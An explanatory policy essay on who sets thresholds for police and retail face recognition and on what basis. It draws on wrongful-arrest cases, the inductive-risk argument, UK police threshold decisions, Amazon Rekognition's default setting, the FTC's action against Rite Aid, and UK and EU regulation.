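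About 215,600 of the year's searches returned at least one candidate. If reviewers and officers chose the wrong person in one in a thousand of those searches, they would wrongly suspect over 200 people a year. The true rate is unknown, and patchy records make it harder to find out. A force could measure it as Evans and colleagues did, by adding searches with known answers to the normal caseload. Some of the added searches should be for people known to be absent from the gallery, because only they can show how often reviewers confirm a lookalike when there is no correct match.

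### Wrongful arrests after face searches

The Federation of American Scientists counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the US linked to face recognition by March 2026, mostly of Black people. The count includes only mistakes that came to light, and calculating an error rate would also require the number of searches and arrests. The cases are more useful for showing where the process failed.

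Some of the searches should not have produced a name. Police arrested Christopher Gatlin for a brutal assault after identifying him from a grainy picture of a hooded, partly hidden face. The picture that led police to Robert Williams was also poor. A stricter threshold, or a rule against searching with such images, might have prevented both matches. In Gatlin's case, police also failed by arresting him without corroborating evidence. He spent 17 months in jail and needed two years to clear his name.

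In other cases, police already had the evidence that should have cleared the suspect, or could easily have got it. Porcha Woodruff was eight months pregnant when police held her for 11 hours over a carjacking, although surveillance footage showed that the suspect was not pregnant. A grandmother in Tennessee spent nearly six months in jail and lost her home because of a bank fraud in North Dakota, a state she had never visited. These arrests would be inexcusable at any threshold. Even very good software will sometimes return a stranger who looks just like the suspect, and even a careful second comparison of the faces may only confirm the resemblance.

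In *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition*, McConvey (2026) blames the Jacksonville police for treating facial recognition candidates as probable cause, the legal standard for an arrest, instead of as leads for independent investigation. The warrant application against Robert Dillon, described earlier, is an example.

Evidence that doesn't depend on appearance is a different kind of second test, because its errors have little to do with the software's. In the table's 10,000 searches, a threshold of 0.80 returns the right person 990 times and a stranger 243 times. The reviewer who is easily fooled by lookalikes confirms 90% of the right people, or 891, and about 139 of the strangers, so 87% of confirmed matches are correct. If checking where each person was at the time then clears nine in ten of the wrong people and none of the right ones, 98% of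 the remaining matches are correct.

The extra evidence has this effect only if it is independent. As explained earlier, a witness's choice from a lineup often is not, and the Federation of American Scientists notes that police have sometimes made suggestive remarks that prompted witnesses to confirm a match. A criminal record also adds little when the gallery consists of custody photographs, because nearly everyone the search could return has been arrested before.

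Sometimes the person reviewing an alert has no time to gather more evidence. From 2012 to 2020, the US pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition to alert shop staff to suspected shoplifters. The system often relied on poor photographs, and staff had little training. Staff confronted customers because of false matches, and searched an 11-year-old girl. In a shop or on a street, the person who receives an alert has a few seconds to compare two faces and decide what to do. The threshold therefore has to be strict enough that acting on an alert would be reasonable even if the human check added no information.

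## Who sets the threshold, and on what basis

Someone chooses the threshold that determines which alerts a reviewer sees. That person needs facts about the software and where people use it, but must also judge which errors are worse. Philosophers of science have argued since the 1950s about whether experts can avoid making that judgement.

### The argument from inductive risk

*Inductive risk* is the risk of being wrong when accepting or rejecting a claim on uncertain evidence. In 1953, the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that this risk forces scientists to make moral judgements. As Kaivanto and Steel (2019), in *Adjusting Inferential Thresholds to Reflect Non-Epistemic Values*, summarize it, the argument runs roughly as follows:

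1. Scientists accept and reject hypotheses as part of their work.
2. The evidence never makes a hypothesis completely certain.
3. A scientist who accepts a hypothesis has therefore judged that the evidence is strong enough.
4. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be, which is often a moral question.
5. Scientists therefore make moral judgements when they do science.

In Rudner's example, accepting that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient requires much stronger evidence than accepting that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

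Richard Jeffrey argued in 1956 that scientists should only report how probable a hypothesis is, rather than accept or reject it, and leave other people to act on it. Rudner had anticipated this reply, pointing out that a scientist who reports a probability of 80% has accepted the claim that 80% is the right figure, which is also uncertain. That is true, but a small error in a reported probability usually does less harm than a wrong yes or no.

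Jeffrey's division of labour works well when someone has time to consider each case, for example when a patient learns their risk of cancer and then decides whether to have a biopsy. It doesn't work for a camera that scans 28,000 faces in a day, because officers cannot consider a probability for each one. A rule has to determine which faces the system reports to them. Even if Jeffrey's reply could free the software's developer from making the moral judgement, whoever sets that rule still has to make it.

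Heather Douglas argued in 2000 and 2009 that scientists have a moral responsibility to consider the harm their mistakes might do. She extended the argument to earlier steps in research, such as deciding whether to record a doubtful tumour as malignant. Even a scientist who reports only probabilities has made many such decisions in reaching them.

In its tests of face recognition software, the National Physical Laboratory treats a system as fair if the differences between demographic groups are not statistically significant at the 5% level. This limits the risk of calling a fair system biased, but a biased system can easily pass if the test is small. Someone who thought it worse to approve a biased system than to reject a fair one would want a larger test, or a standard that required evidence that the system is fair.

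### Which inputs are facts and which are values

Kaivanto and Steel restate the argument in terms of signal detection theory, using the cost rule derived earlier. Values affect the threshold through the costs, while the ROC curve and the base rate are facts, which an expert can get wrong but is not free to choose.

Their tuberculosis example keeps the values fixed and changes only one fact. In a 1971 study, physicians' answers about the importance of each outcome implied that a missed case is 400 times as bad as a false alarm. The table applies that ratio in three places, using a test whose two bell curves are 1 standard deviation apart.

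| Place | Prevalence | Slope at the best threshold | Healthy people wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.05% | 5.0 | about 2% |
| Romania, 2006 | 0.12% | 2.1 | about 10% |
| Lusaka province, Zambia, 2009 | 0.87% | 0.28 | about 78% |

People who agree about the harm of each error should still use different thresholds in places with different base rates. Ignoring the base rate can look like a value judgement. Tuberculosis is up to 17 times as common in US prisons as in the general population. A prison doctor who used the general threshold would be treating a missed case as only about 23 times as bad as a false alarm, instead of 400 times. Kaivanto and Steel note that this can be interpreted as placing a lower value on prisoners' lives, though the doctor may simply not have checked the prevalence.

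The costs mix facts with values. In a 1991 study of lead poisoning that Kaivanto and Steel cite, a missed case cost $6,159, of which $6,096 was an estimate of lost human capital, meaning a person's capacity to earn. How far lead reduces that capacity is a factual question, but using earnings to measure the harm is a value judgement, and a different measure could give a different threshold.

| Input | Fact or value | Who can best supply it |
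|---|---|---|
| Error rates at each threshold | fact | a laboratory that tests images like the operator's |
| Base rate | fact | the operator |
| What happens after each outcome | fact | the operator and the people it happens to |
| How good or bad those outcomes are | value | disputed |

The last two rows cover correct decisions as well as errors. Douglas focuses on the harm from mistakes, but the formula also includes the benefit of correct decisions. For example, if no officer is free to stop a wanted person, a correct alert has very little benefit, and missing that person does almost no extra harm.

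### How UK police raised a threshold and lowered it again

Police chiefs twice changed a threshold for the UK's Police National Database without publishing the facts or values behind either decision. *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* (Wilding and Boffey) describes both decisions, using documents from the National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC), which coordinates the UK's forces. In September 2024, police chiefs learned that the laboratory had found bias in the database's face search software.

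The NPCC ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias but also cut the share of searches that returned a potential match from 56% to 14%. Forces then complained that the system was producing fewer "investigative leads" and, according to the NPCC's documents, that "a once effective tactic" now gave results of limited benefit. The NPCC reversed its decision the following month.

The Home Office says police make about 25,000 searches a month. At that rate, the higher threshold would have left about 10,500 more searches a month without a candidate. That figure does not show how many correct matches the police lost. As with the 74% of searches that returned a candidate in 2025–26, very different mixes of right people and strangers would produce the same totals. The table shows three possible mixes per 100 searches.

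| Subject is in the database | Right person returned, before and after | Only strangers returned, before and after | Correct matches lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10, then 9 | 46, then 5 | 1 |
| 30 | 29, then 13 | 27, then 1 | 16 |
| 55 | 54, then 14 | 2, then 0 | 40 |

In the top row, the higher threshold removes 41 useless lists and loses one correct match, so reversing the increase was probably a mistake. In the bottom row, it loses three-quarters of the correct matches. At a threshold of 0.90, the software still found 92% of the people it should have found on the laboratory's clear photographs, which fits the top row best. But images from crime scenes are often much worse, so the other rows are also possible.

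The NPCC could have found out by having reviewers follow up 500 searches that returned a candidate only at the lower threshold and count how many had led to a confirmed identification. If about 10% had, a sample of that size would have measured the rate to within about 3 percentage points. A force that counts "leads" has no reason to do this, because it counts a search as a lead even when every candidate returned is the wrong person.

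Police forces could see that their searches were returning no matches, and they complained. People whose photographs wrongly appeared in other searches had no way to know, and neither did the data protection regulator, the ICO. Its deputy commissioner said in the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that the regulator had learned of the bias only the week before, despite regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies. Ministers had known since October 2024, according to the Home Office's *Police*, a written answer to Parliament.

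### What the database uses now

The laboratory tested version 5.5 of Cognitec's FaceVACS-DBScan ID software. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* notes that the company had already reached version 5.9, which it says is more accurate and much less biased. The police still appear to be using the old version. In November 2026, the Home Office announced that forces would be able to roll out the replacement, the Idemia algorithm, from 2027.

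The Home Office and the NPCC both refused to tell Wilding and Boffey what threshold the police used. But the Home Office reported in December 2025 that at this threshold the software finds the right person in over 99% of searches for people in the database. The National Physical Laboratory measured 99.0% at a threshold of 0.80 and 97.4% at 0.85, so the police's threshold was probably 0.80 or lower. In that range, the laboratory found large differences in false positives between groups.

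In *Police*, Jones (2026), a Home Office minister, told Parliament that the department issues no guidance on thresholds. A chief constable sets the threshold for every force on the NPCC's behalf, balancing fairness against the "operational imperative" to find true matches. Jones does not say how much weight a false match should carry relative to a missed one. That weighting may matter less with the replacement software, since a wide range of thresholds produced no errors on the laboratory's photographs. With poor images, the police will still have to choose which errors to accept.

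### Essex Police and the threshold of 55

Essex Police has published its threshold for live facial recognition and the advice behind it. After two studies of its software, the force consulted Paul Taylor, the national police chief scientific adviser. According to Essex Police, Taylor advised against going below 50 unless there was an exceptional need to identify as many people as possible, and against going above 55 because the system might then miss offenders who threatened the public. The force chose 55. It could have gone down to 51, but the 1.7% gain in identifications was "not necessarily worth" a 0.23% increase in false alarms.

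Taylor's 1.7 and 0.23 are almost certainly percentage points, measured with the watchlist of 180,000. The laboratory's report has no row for a threshold of 51, but with that watchlist, lowering the threshold from 55 to 50 raised the identification rate from 89.3% to 91.7% and the false positive rate from 0.17% to 0.52%. Those are increases of 2.4 and 0.35 percentage points. Stopping at 51 should give somewhat smaller increases, which fits Taylor's figures.

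That watchlist, with 180,000 people on it, was much larger than any police had used on the street. The National Physical Laboratory expects the false positive rate to be ten times lower with 18,000 people on the list and a hundred times lower with 1,800, while the identification rate stays about the same. Suppose a million people pass the cameras and 1,000 of them are on the watchlist. Lowering the threshold to 51 would find 17 more of them. It would also produce about 2,300 extra false alerts with a watchlist of 180,000, about 230 with one of 18,000, and about 23 with one of 1,800.

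A threshold of 51 has the lower expected cost if a miss is more than *r* times as bad as a false alert, where

$$r = \frac{1-\pi}{\pi}\times\frac{0.23}{1.7}$$

The base rate π is the share of passers-by who are on the watchlist. The table gives *r* for several base rates and the three watchlist sizes.

| Passers-by on the watchlist | List of 180,000 | List of 18,000 | List of 1,800 |
|---|---|---|---|
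| 1 in 100 | 13 | 1.3 | 0.13 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 135 | 14 | 1.4 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,350 | 135 | 14 |

By staying at 55, the force implicitly treated a miss as less serious than these figures. Its choice not to go higher also implies a lower limit. Raising the threshold to 60 would reduce the identification rate by 2.6 points and the false positive rate by 0.12 points, which is worthwhile only if the ratio is below about a third of the figure in the table. With a watchlist of 18,000 and one wanted person per 1,000 passers-by, choosing 55 over both 51 and 60 therefore implies that a miss is between about 5 and 14 times as bad as a false alert. These limits are rough because the laboratory recorded only seven false alerts at 55 and two at 60.

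A ratio between 5 and 14 seems defensible if most people on the list are wanted for minor offences and a false alert can mean half an hour's detention. With a list of 1,800, the choice implies a ratio below 1.4, which is much harder to defend if the list contains violent offenders and most false alerts end in a short conversation. If Taylor weighed the 0.23 points without adjusting them for the size of the force's own watchlist, the advice made a threshold of 51 look far worse than it was.

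Fairness is another possible reason to set the threshold at 55. At a threshold of 50 and with a watchlist of 18,000 people, the laboratory expected a false positive rate of 0.27% for Black women. This was well above the police guideline of 0.1%, and the laboratory judged the system unfair at that setting. With a watchlist of 1,800, the expected rate was 0.027%, and the laboratory judged the system fair. The threshold needed for fairness also depends on the watchlist, so a force that changes its list should reconsider the threshold.

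Essex Police's earlier reasoning was worse. Computer Weekly reports that the force justified a threshold of 0.6 by citing a laboratory test of NEC's software, but the force used different software, which scores faces on a different scale. Campaigners could spot this mistake, and anyone can calculate the ratios above, only because the force put its reasons in writing.

### Amazon's default and the Rite Aid case

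In July 2018, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) used Amazon's face recognition service, Rekognition, to compare photographs of all 535 members of the US Congress with 25,000 public arrest photographs. The ACLU left the threshold at Amazon's default of 80%. The software wrongly matched 28 members, or 5.2%. About 39% of the false matches were people of colour, who made up about 20% of Congress.

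Amazon replied that 80% was suitable for recognizing objects such as hot dogs and chairs, and that police should use at least 95%, a recommendation it later raised to 99%. It reported no false matches at 99% in its own test with about 850,000 faces. This supports Amazon's claim that the threshold was wrong for police work, but it also shows that the default was a poor one, because police who never changed the setting would have used a threshold that Amazon itself considered unsuitable. By the formula for gallery size, the false positive rate of 5.2% would rise to about 48% with 300,000 photographs.

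The figures Amazon and the ACLU gave also covered only false matches. They left out how many people the software would miss at 99%, so they were not enough to establish that 99% was the right threshold. A sheriff's office in Oregon, one of Amazon's best-known police customers, told the news site Gizmodo in 2019 that it used no threshold and had officers look at the top few candidates instead. A vendor that sells the same service for identifying chairs and for identifying criminal suspects could set no default threshold, so that every customer has to choose one.

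Rite Aid's use of face recognition shows what can happen when neither the vendor nor the operator takes responsibility for errors. In December 2023, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, accused the company of using the technology without reasonable safeguards. According to the FTC's complaint, Rite Aid did not test the system's accuracy before using it, and its contract with one vendor disclaimed any warranty of accuracy. Over five days, one watchlist entry produced more than 900 alerts in over 130 shops. No shoplifter could have visited them all in that time, so counting the alerts would have revealed the problem.

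Rite Aid disputed the allegations but accepted a settlement that banned it from using face recognition for surveillance for five years. The FTC had relied on its power to stop unfair practices. By law, a practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. This test resembles the cost rule, since a regulator has to compare the harm of the alerts with their benefits. But the FTC acted more than three years after the company switched the system off, and the settlement did not specify an acceptable threshold.

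### Who should choose

The people who might set a threshold differ in what they know, which errors they suffer from and who can hold them to account.

| | Knows | Suffers from | Answers to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor | how scores behave in its own tests | neither error directly | customers and shareholders |
| Operator | its own cases, staff and follow-up | misses and wasted time | courts and overseers |
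| Scientific adviser | error rates and how uncertain they are | neither error | whoever asked for advice |
| Regulator or legislature | less about local conditions | neither error directly | courts, ministers or voters |
| People affected | what an error does to them | one error or the other | nobody |

The vendor is a poor choice to set the threshold because it knows neither the base rate nor what the customer will do with an alert. It should publish error rates for a range of thresholds, including any differences between groups, and say what images it used, because customers can't easily produce these figures themselves.

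The operator knows most of the local facts and can change the threshold quickly when those facts change. But its position distorts its view of the harm each kind of error does. A police force hears from the victims when a crime goes unsolved, while a stranger whose photograph appears in a search usually never finds out. One would expect such one-sided complaints to lead to a decision like the reversal of the database's threshold. In a shop, the bias might go the other way if confronting an innocent customer leads to a lawsuit.

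A scientific adviser can check the calculations and warn that a small test with no false alerts doesn't mean there will be none on the street. But the adviser has no special authority to decide how many innocent people police may stop to find one offender. Taylor's advice to Essex Police mixed these two roles. It would have been more useful if it had told the force how many extra identifications and false alerts to expect at a threshold of 51, given the size of its own watchlist, and let the force say which threshold it preferred.

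The people affected have the best claim to judge how bad the errors are. But, as with fraud alerts, false alarms and misses often affect different people, who will want different thresholds. Asking a representative group of citizens reduces this problem, since most of them do not know which error they will suffer. The UK government has surveyed 3,920 adults about police use of face recognition, according to the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026). A similar survey could ask how many mistaken stops people would accept to find one person wanted for burglary, or for murder.

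A majority could still choose a threshold whose false alerts fall mainly on a minority. If Black women are far more likely than white men to trigger a false alert, averaging everyone's preferences gives too little weight to the people at greatest risk. A legislature or regulator therefore has good reason to set a limit on false positives for each group that no survey or police force can override.

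A legislature could set limits on error rates and a range of acceptable cost ratios for each use. Writing a particular score into law would be a mistake, because that score could mean something different after a software update. The operator would choose a threshold within the legal limits, using its own base rate and watchlist, and publish its reasons. People with local knowledge would then supply the facts, while an elected body would make the main value judgement. One drawback is that criminals might learn something from published thresholds, although the Metropolitan Police already publishes the threshold for each of its live deployments.

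### What the rules require

British police currently work under professional guidance and several general laws, including data protection law and the duty to consider equality. The guideline of one false alert per 1,000 faces limits the rate of false alerts, but each force sets its own threshold. *UK sets rules for live facial recognition in immigration enforcement* (McConvey, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the UK's Immigration Enforcement set rules for its own live deployments, including accuracy thresholds and watchlist safeguards.

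On 4 November 2026, the government announced plans for a new law on police use of facial recognition. Under the plans, set out in the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), an independent watchdog could ask a court to stop a force that breaks the rules from using the technology. Police would have to use independently tested software and follow a legal code of practice, and businesses would have a separate code. The announcement contains no requirement to justify or publish a threshold, though the codes could add one.

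In *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (17 November 2026), the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner welcomed the government's plans but listed important gaps. The government had not explained who will decide whether a particular use works well enough and is acceptable, or how national technical standards will be developed. Both questions bear directly on who sets thresholds. At that date, the government had not yet put before Parliament the Police Reform Bill, which is to contain the new rules.

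The European Union's AI Act came into force in August 2024. Since February 2025, it has banned police from using live face recognition in public places except for a few purposes, such as finding missing people or suspects in serious crimes. Its duties for other high-risk systems, which include accuracy requirements, also cover software that searches for a face in a database. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone them to 2 December 2027.

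Under those duties, a developer must test its system against measures and "probabilistic thresholds" chosen in advance to suit the intended purpose. It must state the system's accuracy in the customer instructions and record its main design choices and trade-offs in technical documents that regulators can inspect. These rules come close to requiring a justification, but they apply mainly to the developer, and the thresholds are standards for passing a test. The police force that later picks the operating threshold may choose a different point on the curve.

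The Act also forbids organizations from acting on a face match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for police, border and immigration authorities if lawmakers consider it disproportionate. The requirement may catch some false matches, though fewer than if the two people's errors were independent. It does not limit how many false matches the software may send them.

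Public bodies must assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before they first use it, and report the results to a regulator. A careful assessment would have to discuss the threshold, because the risk to innocent people depends on it. But the Act does not explicitly require public bodies to explain why they chose a threshold or to make it public.
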